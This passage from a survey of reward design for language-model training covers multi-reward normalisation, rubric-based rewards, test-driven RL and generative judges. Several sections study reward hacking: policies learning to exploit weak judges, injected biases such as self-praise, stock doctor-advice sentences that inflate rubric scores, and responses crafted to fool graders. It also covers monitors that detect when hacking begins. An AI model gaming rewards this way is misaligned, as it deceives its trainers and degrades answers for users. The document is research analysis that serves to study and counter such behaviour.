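Separate normalisation has been more clearly useful for constraints. When GRPO normalises a combined score, the influence of each part depends on how much it varies within the group. If four of eight rollouts succeed and one breaks a rule, the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.33, so with equal multipliers the rule has only two-thirds of the reward's influence. Raising one multiplier also changes the shared denominator, which changes the influence of every other part. Girgis and colleagues avoid this by normalising each part before applying the multipliers, which made training more stable and improved compliance in a gridworld, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task. *Faithful GRPO* (2026) applies the same approach to visual reasoning, and adds that fixed multipliers set a single trade-off and cannot enforce a threshold.

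### Equal weights, unequal influence

Weights can also mislead when a judge supplies the scores. Suppose a judge grades an email on whether it names a deadline and whether its tone is warm. It might score the first criterion around +10 when the email meets it and −10 when it doesn't, but the vaguer second criterion only +1 and −1. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, call this gap the criterion's *reward gain*:

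$$\Delta_k = \mathbb{E}[D_k \mid \text{met}] - \mathbb{E}[D_k \mid \text{not met}]$$

where $D_k$ is the judge's score on criterion $k$. The gains here are 20 and 2, so with equal weights the deadline counts ten times as much as the tone.

When Fan and colleagues, with access to the true labels, rescaled the scores to give every criterion the same gain, the share of response groups that one judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the random error in that criterion's scores, so the rescaled tone score would be mostly noise.

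Their alternative limits how far any one score can pull the total. For each group of responses, it splits all the judge's scores into a low and a high cluster, takes the median of each, and clips every score to the range between the two medians. Clipping raised the share of correct rankings from 75.3% to 77.2%. It had a larger effect on training, where a model trained on the clipped scores got 52.2 out of 100 on a writing benchmark, compared with 45.8 for one trained on raw scores and 43.3 before training.

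Yuan and colleagues instead change the weights during training. Their method, AMRP, computes

$$w_i = K \, \frac{S_i V_i P_i}{\sum_j S_j V_j P_j}$$

where $S_i$ is large when reward $i$ lags behind the average of the rewards, $V_i$ when it is volatile, and $P_i$ when it has stopped improving. If accuracy stands at 0.1 while format and length are both at 0.95, the $S$ terms alone would give accuracy a weight of 2.6 and the other two 0.2 each. A well-formatted, short wrong answer is then worth 0.4 instead of 2.

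With AMRP, Qwen3-4B reached an average accuracy of 60.7% on the three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.5% for a plain sum with fixed equal weights. GDPO with equal weights reached 52.5%, which is still below the untrained model. AMRP's gains were much smaller for open-ended writing, where the three rewards mostly rose together. AMRP also assumes that every reward is worth raising, so it would give more and more weight to a faulty reward that stays low.

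### Tests in place of a reward function

Yu, Wu and Ke, in *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2026), replace the hand-written reward function with a set of tests on whole rollouts. *Pass-fail tests* define success, and *indicative tests* return numbers, such as average speed, that guide learning. The algorithm compares two rollouts in a fixed sequence:

1. If both pass every pass-fail test, they tie.
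2. Otherwise, the one that passes more tests wins.
3. If the counts are equal, the algorithm checks the pass-fail tests one by one, starting with the test that past rollouts failed most often.
4. If that doesn't separate them, it compares the indicative results, starting with the measure that past training has improved least.

A small network then learns to turn the indicative results into a return that agrees with these comparisons, and a second network divides that return into rewards for individual steps. The policy still trains on a scalar, but nobody has to write its formula by hand.

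The authors tested the method on simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite. In one task, a two-legged walker must run at a speed of 8 with its torso upright and at a height of at least 1.2. The benchmark's own reward is

$$\frac{3 \cdot \text{stand} + \text{upright}}{4} \cdot \frac{5 \cdot \text{move} + 1}{6}$$

with each component between 0 and 1. A walker that runs at full speed with a standing score of only 0.6 gets 0.70, while one that stands perfectly but has a movement score of 0.5 gets 0.58. The policy trained on this reward did in fact run too low. The test-driven policy matched its speed and met both posture requirements, although its measurements fluctuated more.

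Across the tasks, the method matched or beat the hand-written rewards when both used the learning algorithm SAC. It was slower early on because it had to learn the reward as well as the policy. With PPO, it fell well short on some tasks. The tests used the same measurements as the benchmark's rewards, so the experiments show that designers can do without the weights, but they don't show that tests are easier to devise from scratch.

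### Someone still has to choose

One objection is that these methods only move the arbitrary decision somewhere else. Someone still has to choose the constant $d$ in Safe RLHF, the primary goal for a gate, and the threshold for each pass-fail test. The theorem that several rewards with minimum returns can express more tasks than one reward does not determine how to choose those minimums.

Attempts to automate the choice of primary reward have the same problem. Li and colleagues train briefly on each reward alone and choose the one that moves the policy least, on the theory that shortcuts require unusual behaviour. This rule picked correctness in every setting they tried, but it would also pick a reward that the policy never earns, since that reward wouldn't move the policy at all. AMRP's results also look better only if one already considers accuracy most important. By the plain average of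 accuracy, format and length, Qwen3-4B scored 66.8 with AMRP and 75.4 with the fixed weights.

Keeping rewards separate still leaves designers with a choice, but some choices are much easier to state and check than others. Anyone can count whether an agent broke a rule in more than 1% of its rollouts, whereas the effect of a weight of 0.5 depends on how hard the goals are and how much the scores vary. When Liu and colleagues cut the weight on length from 0.75 to 0.5, the share of overlong responses didn't consistently rise. After they made the length reward conditional on correctness, lowering its weight relaxed the limit steadily, as a designer would expect. Fan and colleagues found that a benchmark's official importance weights produced worse rankings than equal weights in four of ten settings.

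Even when a limit is clear, the designer must still decide how to penalise breaking it. Lamb and colleagues compared eleven training objectives for agents with explicit budgets. One objective gives 0 to any rollout that exceeds its budget, the same as for failing within budget, so a failing agent has no reason to stop in time. Another gives −1, which makes failing within budget better than failing over it. The −1 version generally produced the best compliance, while a penalty that grows smoothly with the excess most often produced the most successes within budget, so no objective was best at both.

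## Rubrics: grading a response criterion by criterion

A rubric replaces a single overall mark with a list of weighted criteria, such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X". A judge decides which criteria the response meets, and the reward is the weighted sum of those decisions. Rubrics are useful for tasks such as answering medical questions, where no unit test can check whether an answer is good and a mark out of ten doesn't show how much accuracy, completeness and tone each contributed. The criteria usually change from prompt to prompt, but because the reward is still a weighted sum, meeting an easy criterion can offset missing an important one.

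### From criteria to a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 prompts in medicine and about 20,000 in science. In the simplest version, GPT-4o-mini marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weight of the met criteria divided by the total weight. Essential criteria count 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Criteria about common mistakes are worded positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", and count 0.9.

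Other rubrics list faults directly and give them negative weights. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that keeps the reward between 0 and 1 in this case, although their own training rubrics had no negative weights:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a rubric gives +5 for naming the likely cause of a rash, +3 for advising a visit to a doctor and −2 for making a false statement. An answer that names the cause, omits the advice and contains a false statement earns 5 of the 10 available points, or 0.5. Adding a stock sentence that advises seeing a doctor raises the reward to 0.8. Correcting the false statement instead would raise it only to 0.7 and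 take more medical knowledge.

HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, subtracts points for faults and divides the result by the total positive points available. The two answers would then score 3/8 and 6/8. The choice of formula makes no difference to GRPO, because both formulas shift or rescale the same sum, $\sum_k w_k g_k$, equally for every response to a prompt, and GRPO's normalisation removes such changes.

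Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10. This worked best overall, though it hides how much each criterion counted. Compared with training on a judge's marks without a rubric, it improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions (both figures are relative). A smaller experiment with HealthBench's own prompts helps to explain the gain:

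| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Mark out of ten | 23.9% |
| Mark out of ten, with a reference answer for comparison | 31.7% |
| Mark guided by a rubric generated without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Mark guided by a human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Mark guided by a rubric generated from the reference answer | 35.9% |

Most of the improvement came from showing the judge a reference answer, which needs no rubric. A rubric generated without that answer did only 0.3 points better than the reference answer alone, although Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpasses reference-based grading. GPT-4o-mini also graded their main HealthBench comparison, so the policy may partly have learned what this judge scores highly. The multiple-choice result is more reliable evidence because grading it needs little judgement.

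### Who writes the criteria

Physicians' time is expensive, so most training rubrics come from language models. Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o and o3-mini write theirs from reference answers. They also tried using one list of general criteria, such as being concise, for every prompt, but it did worse because it missed what each question required. Prompt-specific rubrics also helped judges tell an answer approved by a practitioner from a deliberately altered version. They raised accuracy at every judge size, and most for the smallest.

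*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) arranges the methods by how specific their criteria are to the prompt. A constitution is a fixed set of principles for all prompts, an instance-specific rubric belongs to one prompt, and a self-evolving rubric changes as the policy learns. Some rubrics grade individual reasoning steps. Shan and Shao also note that a rubric becomes part of the judge's prompt, so its wording and layout can affect the scores.

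### A checker where possible, a judge elsewhere

Some criteria don't need a judge's opinion. If a question asks what time a clock in a photograph shows, a program can check the final answer exactly, while a judge may have to decide whether the response described the hands correctly. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RLR3, a method that assigns each criterion to either a program or a judge. For a checkable criterion, a language model extracts the relevant value from the response, and a program compares it with the known answer. The same language model judges the other criteria, scoring each 0, 0.5 or 1. About 61% of the criteria used to train this grading model were checkable.

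The extraction step could reintroduce judgement, so RLR3 restricts what the grading model is given. It isn't given the correct value during extraction, because it might copy that value instead of extracting the one in the response. It is never given the image, because it might work out the answer itself and credit the response with it. RLR3 also bars the rubric generator from turning a complicated claim into a yes-or-no question for the checker, since the extractor would then be making the judgement.

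RLR3 also has a gate that gives a response no reward if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. If naming the cause and avoiding false statements were essential in the rash example, the stock sentence would not raise the flawed answer's reward.

Yu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter vision-language model on each of three datasets, once with only a final-answer checker and once with RLR3. The model averaged 73.5 on 15 benchmarks before training. The answer checker alone raised this to 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4, and RLR3 raised it to 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2. The gains are modest, and for both methods the team reported the checkpoint that did best on those same benchmarks. RLR3 also rescales the scores within each group, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the checkers.

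An audit with 1,000 deliberately bad responses comes closer. It measured how often the grading model gave undeserved credit:

| Kind of response | RLR3 | Without checkers | With correct values visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| Written to fool the grader | 18.0% | 21.2% | 22.4% |

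On ordinary responses, accuracy was about 95% in all three versions, so a standard accuracy test would not have shown the difference. Checkers can still fail on adversarial responses, where RLR3 gave undeserved credit on 21.4% of checkable criteria and 13.7% of judged ones. The program compares values exactly, but a response can presumably mislead the model that extracts them.

### What a policy learns from a weak judge

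Training on a judge's scores also reinforces its mistakes. To measure this effect, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger and much more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses against the same rubrics, but its verdicts did not affect the reward. On the untrained model's responses, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92.1% of each.

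Their main measure, the *exploitation rate*, looks only at what training has just changed. Every 25 steps, they find the criteria that the training judge credits now but didn't credit at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

$N_k$ is 1 if the credit is new, and $J_k$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the new credits have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the panel unanimously rejects only the one with weight 3, the rate is 30%. Requiring unanimity makes this a cautious estimate.

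| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The starting rate was 39%, even though the judge wrongly credited only 10.3% of medical criteria, because the untrained model met only about a quarter of the criteria by weight. Wrong credits therefore already made up roughly a third of all credits, and training increased that share. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to a peak of 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36, while the weak judge's reward kept climbing. The exploitation rate rose by about 25 points for policies with both 14 and 32 billion parameters, so a larger policy does not prevent this.

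HealthBench scores, which GPT-4.1 graded, also fell. With the weak judge, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain (Mahmoud and colleagues write 25%, which doesn't match their table). With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450.

Mahmoud and colleagues then used language models to sort 53,447 wrong credits by the kind of judging error:

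- In 36.0%, the judge accepted part of a compound criterion, such as a recommendation without the second recommendation that the criterion also required.
- In 34.6%, it credited something that the response only implied, or accepted a claim without the required explanation.
- In 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic in place of the specific claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. So a better judge seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often.

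The panel's members are hardly more accurate than the strong judge, so some of the 15–28% of new credits that they reject may be correct. Against medical and science experts' labels, the members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights passes and failures equally. On the two sets of labels, the strong judge scored 80.2 and 80.1, and the weak one 76.3 and 74.5. Panel error is a less likely explanation for the rise under the weak judge, particularly as HealthBench scores fell too.

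Running three frontier models at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that uses only the policy itself, the *self-internalization gap*. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions and sample ten responses per prompt. The policy then computes how probable each response is with the rubric and without it:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\bigl[\ell(o \mid x) - \ell(o \mid x, C)\bigr]$$

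Here $o$ is a response, $x$ the prompt, $C$ the rubric, and $\ell$ the average log-probability per token. If $\ell$ averages −0.8 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, the gap is −0.4. A gap close to zero means that the policy now answers much as it would if given the rubric.

In all four runs, this gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 or higher and peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it couldn't have been used to decide when to stop a run with the weak judge early. The gap works as a signal because responses written with the rubric are good by the rubric's standards. Even the untrained model scored 0.75 in medicine when it could see the rubric, compared with 0.25 when it couldn't. But the gap probably can't reveal omissions in a rubric, because its target responses follow that same rubric.

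### Adding one known bias at a time

Real judges have many preferences at once, which makes it hard to tell which of them a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by adding a single artificial bias to a judge's score:

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha b$$

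The bonus $b$ is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the response, and $\alpha$ is 0.5 in the main experiments. The features are particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed layout. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trains on the biased score, while the researchers track the clean one. They date the start of hacking to the step at which the difference between the two scores and the share of top-scoring responses with the feature have both passed set thresholds.

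The policy exploited the bias in six of eight runs, at very different times. Wang and colleagues relate the timing to an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, which compares how common the feature is in successful and unsuccessful responses. If 20% of successful responses and 30% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the odds are 0.25 and 0.43, and the ratio is 0.58.

| Training data | Added bias | Odds ratio | Start of hacking |
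|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct (following instructions) | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | Step 68 |

On each dataset, hacking started sooner when the feature already tended to accompany good answers, probably because training reinforces such a feature along with the good answers before the policy has found the bonus. The pattern rests on three runs per dataset, but it also held with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. Once hacking started, shortcuts that were harder to produce seemed to spread more slowly. The layout shortcut was the slowest to spread, and Qwen3-4B produced the required layout in 66% of attempts when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other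 features.

After training on HealthBench with a bonus for self-praise, the model scored 36.1 there, below both the 42.8 it scored before any training and the 47.4 it scored after training without the bonus. The "clean" judge has its own biases, so its score is a reference point rather than the true quality.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the start of hacking without seeing the clean scores. Its estimates for the six runs were off by 120 steps in total. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Since all six runs contained hacking, this comparison doesn't measure false alarms.

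### What the rubric leaves out

Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can reward worse answers if the rubric omits something important. To separate this problem from judging errors, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the strong judge and had the panel compare its answers with the original model's. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original on 78.4%. The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

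| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to criteria that only require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing. These made up 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while criteria against errors or unwanted content made up 8.6%. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could be misleading or bloated. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the others fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, like the stock sentence in the rash example, rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Responses nearly tripled in length.

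Longer answers also contained more incorrect claims. Responses that met more of the presence criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims too, but the proportion of their claims that were incorrect was almost unrelated to how many criteria they met. So the model seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it said more. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues don't claim to have established the cause.

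The size of the panel's preference also depends on its instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues told the judges that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate answer. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the same instructions and then a different set. One of their trained models beat the model it was trained from in 20.7% of comparisons under the first set and 88.6% under the second. The 78.4% figure is therefore best read as the view of judges who were told to value accuracy and brevity. Patients might well agree, but this experiment did not measure their preferences.

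Replacing the weak training judge with the strong one also partly fixes this problem. It cut the fall in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Fixing the rest would require a more complete rubric or a different kind of reward.

### Repairs aimed at the judge's errors

Grading every rollout with a stronger judge would reduce judging errors, but it is expensive. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and makes its errors harder to exploit by leaving a new random 30% or 50% of a prompt's criteria out of the reward at each training step. All the responses in a GRPO group are graded on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

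Dropping criteria at random should work against responses that depend on a single criterion. Suppose two responses each lead their group's average by 10 points, one entirely on a single criterion and the other by 1 point on each of ten. If every criterion has an even chance of being dropped, both leads average 5 points. But the first lead has a standard deviation of 5 points and the second only 1.6, so the single-criterion lead is a much noisier signal to learn from. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven mechanism.

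They tested the method with Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the results on benchmarks outside the training data. These are the stronger judge's scores for the largest model:

| Benchmark | Dropout | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
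| ResearchQA (science) | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| ResearchQA (science) | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slows the decline but does not prevent it. On ResearchQA, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 points without it. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a better model than continuing with dropout, but finding the peak requires a stronger judge or a measure such as the self-internalization gap.

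Near-duplicate criteria make dropout less effective, because a shortcut still earns reward if either copy remains. Dropout at 50% removes both copies only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a group raises this to half, and it further improved the stronger judge's scores in both domains and at every model size. Another method, POW3R, gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the responses in a group. It finished at 27.0 on HealthBench-Hard, below ordinary training, perhaps because it concentrates the reward on the criteria that the policy is learning to game.

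None of this can add a criterion that the rubric lacks. Dropout seems to address judging errors instead, and the share of criteria that only the weak judge credited fell from 37.3% to 29.5% on ResearchQA.

### Repairs aimed at missing criteria

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for omissions in a rubric before training begins. One language model writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. For example, if the rubric checks only that a response names Paris as the capital of France, the response might do so and then place Paris in Asia. A judge grades the response against the rubric, and a second judge confirms that the defect is real and serious. A repair model then revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad response now loses reward and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

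The revised rubrics picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics from a single prompt and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible defects instead of writing out the bad response. The number of criteria barely grew, from 4.36 to 4.66 per rubric on one benchmark, so the improvement came mostly from better criteria.

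In training, RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of model and measure. With Qwen2.5-3B, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the best competing method. The evidence that RubricArmor reduces reward hacking is indirect, because the team showed that its lead survives adjustments for length and style but didn't compare the training judge's scores with a stronger judge's as training progressed. The method also depends on an attacking model guessing what the policy will later discover, and filling gaps in a rubric does little to stop a judge from misapplying it.

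Ryu and colleagues change the reward itself. They describe the usual rubric reward as *recall*, the share of the desired content that a response covers, and add *precision*, the share of its sentences that are both necessary and correct. Their method, FORK, splits the response into sentences, and a judge matches them to criteria. Each criterion has one point of credit to divide among the sentences that address it, so repetition earns little. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the judge sets. The reward is

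$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

where $P$ is precision, $R$ is recall, and a larger $\beta$ favours recall. Suppose a ten-sentence answer has eight necessary and correct sentences and covers half the rubric. With $\beta = 1$, it scores 0.62. Ten more sentences, of which two are useful, raise the coverage to 0.6 but lower the precision to 0.5, and the reward falls to 0.55. The ordinary rubric reward would have risen.

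Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical prompts with several rewards, and GPT-5.4 graded the results:

| Training reward | Recall | Precision | Preferred to the original | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Standard rubric | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Rubric plus general criteria for necessity and correctness | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
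| Rubric with more weight on avoiding faults | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Rubric updated during training (OnlineRubrics) | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| Judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK, $\beta = 1$ | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

Adding the missing criteria hardly helped, and neither did giving more weight to the existing criteria against faults. One plausible reason is that a yes-or-no criterion against padding gives the same penalty for one needless sentence as for thirty. FORK instead applies a penalty for every sentence.

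Much of FORK's advantage in preference comes simply from asking about overall quality. A reward based on a judge's overall preference did almost as well on preference, though it covered less of the rubric. FORK also lost some rubric coverage on ResearchQA, where its recall was 58.9%, compared with 64.4% for the standard reward, but the win rate against the original model rose from 16.1% to 67.1%. Both rewards favored qualities that also counted in the evaluation, but the models trained with them still beat the original in more than 80% of comparisons under the second set of judging instructions.

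FORK addresses omissions but not judging errors, and it may create more opportunities for such errors. The training judge's verdicts on whether a sentence was necessary correlated with those of frontier models at only 0.53, although this was for direct verdicts, and FORK's credit system proved more reliable. FORK also bases necessity on the rubric, so a stock sentence that satisfies a criterion of its own, such as advice to consult a doctor, would still get full credit.

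Updating the rubric during training is meant to catch problems that nobody foresaw. At each step, OnlineRubrics compares the current policy's responses with those of a control model, here the original model, and adds criteria based on the differences. This could address omissions, but the table shows only a slight improvement, and the responses remained almost as long as with a fixed rubric. On HealthBench, OnlineRubrics won 22.1% of comparisons with the original model, more than the standard reward (7.1%) but far less than FORK (74.1%). When Ryu and colleagues kept FORK's formula but generated new precision criteria at every step, the model won only 14.3% of comparisons on the medical test set, compared with 44.0% for two fixed criteria. These tests come from a competing method's developers and cover one small policy, so they don't rule the approach out. But the new criteria still depend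 on a judge, and Shan and Shao warn that when the rubric and policy change together, the criteria can drift and the two can reinforce each other's errors.

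## Judges that reason before they score

Someone has to write a judge's rubric, and the judge can still misapply it. A *generative reward model* is a language model that writes a critique or a chain of reasoning before it gives a score or picks a winner. It can also write the criteria it applies. The older *scalar reward model* outputs only a number. Researchers usually build one by replacing a language model's final, text-producing layer with one that outputs a single value, then training the model to score preferred responses above rejected ones.

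Nobody can inspect why a scalar model gave a score, and scalar models often transfer poorly to new kinds of task. Developers hope that written reasoning will fix both weaknesses. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the first. A student asks for a review of behavioural neuroscience that uses analogies, and the second of two answers is labelled the better one in the benchmark. A scalar model scored the answers 0.4665 and 0.3209, which is the wrong order, without giving a reason. The team's generative model, DeepSeek-GRM, wrote four weighted criteria, credited the second answer with more creative metaphors, and scored the two 8 and 9, so a reader can see its reasons and dispute them.

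The evidence on transfer is more mixed. Liu and colleagues trained both kinds of model from the same 27-billion-parameter base, on the same data as far as the formats allowed. These are their accuracies at picking the best response:

| Benchmark | Scalar | Generative |
|---|---|---|
| Reward Bench (chat, reasoning, safety) | 81.7% | 86.0% |
| PPE, human preferences | 68.3% | 64.7% |
| PPE, tasks with checkable answers | 66.7% | 59.8% |
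| RMB (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 57.9% | 69.0% |
| Average | 68.6% | 69.9% |

The scalar model was close to chance at picking the more harmless of two responses, with 51.0% accuracy against 76.1% for the generative model. On a set of programming problems, the generative model was close to chance at 50.1%, while the scalar model reached 68.8%. In this comparison, reasoning affected which tasks the judge failed on more than how often it failed overall.

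### DeepSeek-GRM, step by step

DeepSeek-GRM takes a prompt and any number of responses, and grades them as follows:

1. It writes principles for this particular prompt, usually with weights.
2. It writes a critique of each response under those principles.
3. It gives each response a score from 1 to 10, which a program extracts from the text.
4. It repeats the whole process several times, with the responses in shuffled order, and adds up each response's scores.
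5. Optionally, a second model rates the critiques, and only the scores from the best-rated ones count.

One of the paper's examples shows why the last two steps help. A user wants a function that computes a number sequence. Response 1 adds a stray term to the formula, while Response 2 is correct.

| Critique | Response 1 | Response 2 | Second model's rating of the critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 8 | −15.8 |
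| Second | 5 | 9 | 1.3 |
| Third | 7 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Total | 20 | 27 | |

The first critique wrongly identifies an error in both responses, so it scores them equally. The other two critiques identify the real mistake and outvote the first. Without the first critique, the totals would be 12 and 19.

Adding scores also gives a finer scale, since three scores from 1 to 10 can total anything from 3 to 30. Adding scores helps a scalar model little, because it returns the same number every time. Liu and colleagues also tested a hybrid that writes a critique but gets its score from a separate numerical layer. Taking eight samples improved it by only 0.3 points, because the score barely changed even when the critique changed a lot.

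The principles a model writes for itself don't necessarily make it a more accurate judge. When GPT-4o wrote its own before judging a set of hard chat comparisons, its accuracy went from 76.1% to 75.9%. Keeping only the principles that had led to correct verdicts raised it to 77.8%, but that filter used the right answers to the same comparisons. In a better test, GPT-4o used principles that the trained DeepSeek-GRM had written without access to the answers, and its accuracy reached 78.1%.

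DeepSeek-GRM learned to write principles and critiques in two stages. It first learned to imitate critiques from an older DeepSeek model. The team discarded critiques with wrong verdicts, along with comparisons that the older model always got right. For some comparisons, the team told the older model which response was best, and the resulting critiques sometimes skipped the reasoning. The second stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO. When there were several responses, the reward was +1 if DeepSeek-GRM gave the best one the highest score and −1 otherwise. The reward did not depend on whether the principles or the critique made sense.

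Sampling more critiques improved average accuracy over the four benchmarks:

| Critiques per comparison | Simple voting | Voting with the second model's filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9% | – |
| 8 | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| 32 | 71.0% | 72.8% |

The 67.9% is for a critique sampled with some randomness. When the model always picks its most likely next word, a single critique gets 69.9%. 32 votes add only 1.1 points to that, or 2.9 with the filter. The filter is itself a scalar reward model, trained to predict whether a critique's verdict is right, so the best version of DeepSeek-GRM still relies on a score that comes with no reasoning to inspect.

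Liu and colleagues also argue that using more computation at judging time can help more than using a larger judge. On Reward Bench, the 27-billion-parameter model scored 88.5% with 32 votes, and a 671-billion-parameter version scored 88.4% with one critique. However, the larger model was trained without the reinforcement learning stage, so it could probably have scored higher.

The main drawback is speed. A scalar model reads a response once, whereas a generative one has to write hundreds of words about it. Sampling in parallel limits the delay but doesn't reduce the total computation, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this holds back large-scale use in reinforcement learning. They left training a policy with DeepSeek-GRM to future work.

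### Longer reasoning about two responses

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a simpler design, RRM, which reasons about exactly two responses for as long as it needs and then must pick one. Its developers started from models that already produced long chains of reasoning and trained them with GRPO on about 420,000 pairs, again with a reward of +1 for the right verdict and −1 for the wrong one.

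They also trained a second judge, DirectJudge, on the same pairs from the same base models, but had it give its verdict immediately. This isolates the effect of reasoning better than a comparison between unrelated reward models does. The results on RewardBench were:

| Category | 7B, immediate verdict | 7B, reasoning first | 32B, immediate verdict | 32B, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.0% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 94.7% |
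| Hard chat | 69.7% | 70.4% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| Safety | 85.5% | 80.7% | 89.5% | 90.7% |
| Reasoning | 79.5% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 98.3% |
| Overall | 80.2% | 82.2% | 90.4% | 91.2% |

Most of the benefit is in the reasoning category, which contains mathematics and code. In the other categories, reasoning first hurt the judge about as often as it helped. That seems plausible, since working through a proof can expose a mistake, while predicting which of two chat replies people will like involves less to work out.

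RRM also does much better than DeepSeek-GRM on questions with checkable answers, where DeepSeek-GRM was weakest. On three sets of these questions, the larger RRM picked the correct response 80.7% of the time with a single verdict, compared with 63.6% for DeepSeek-GRM with 32 votes. Some of this gap probably comes from RRM's base models, which were already good at mathematics.

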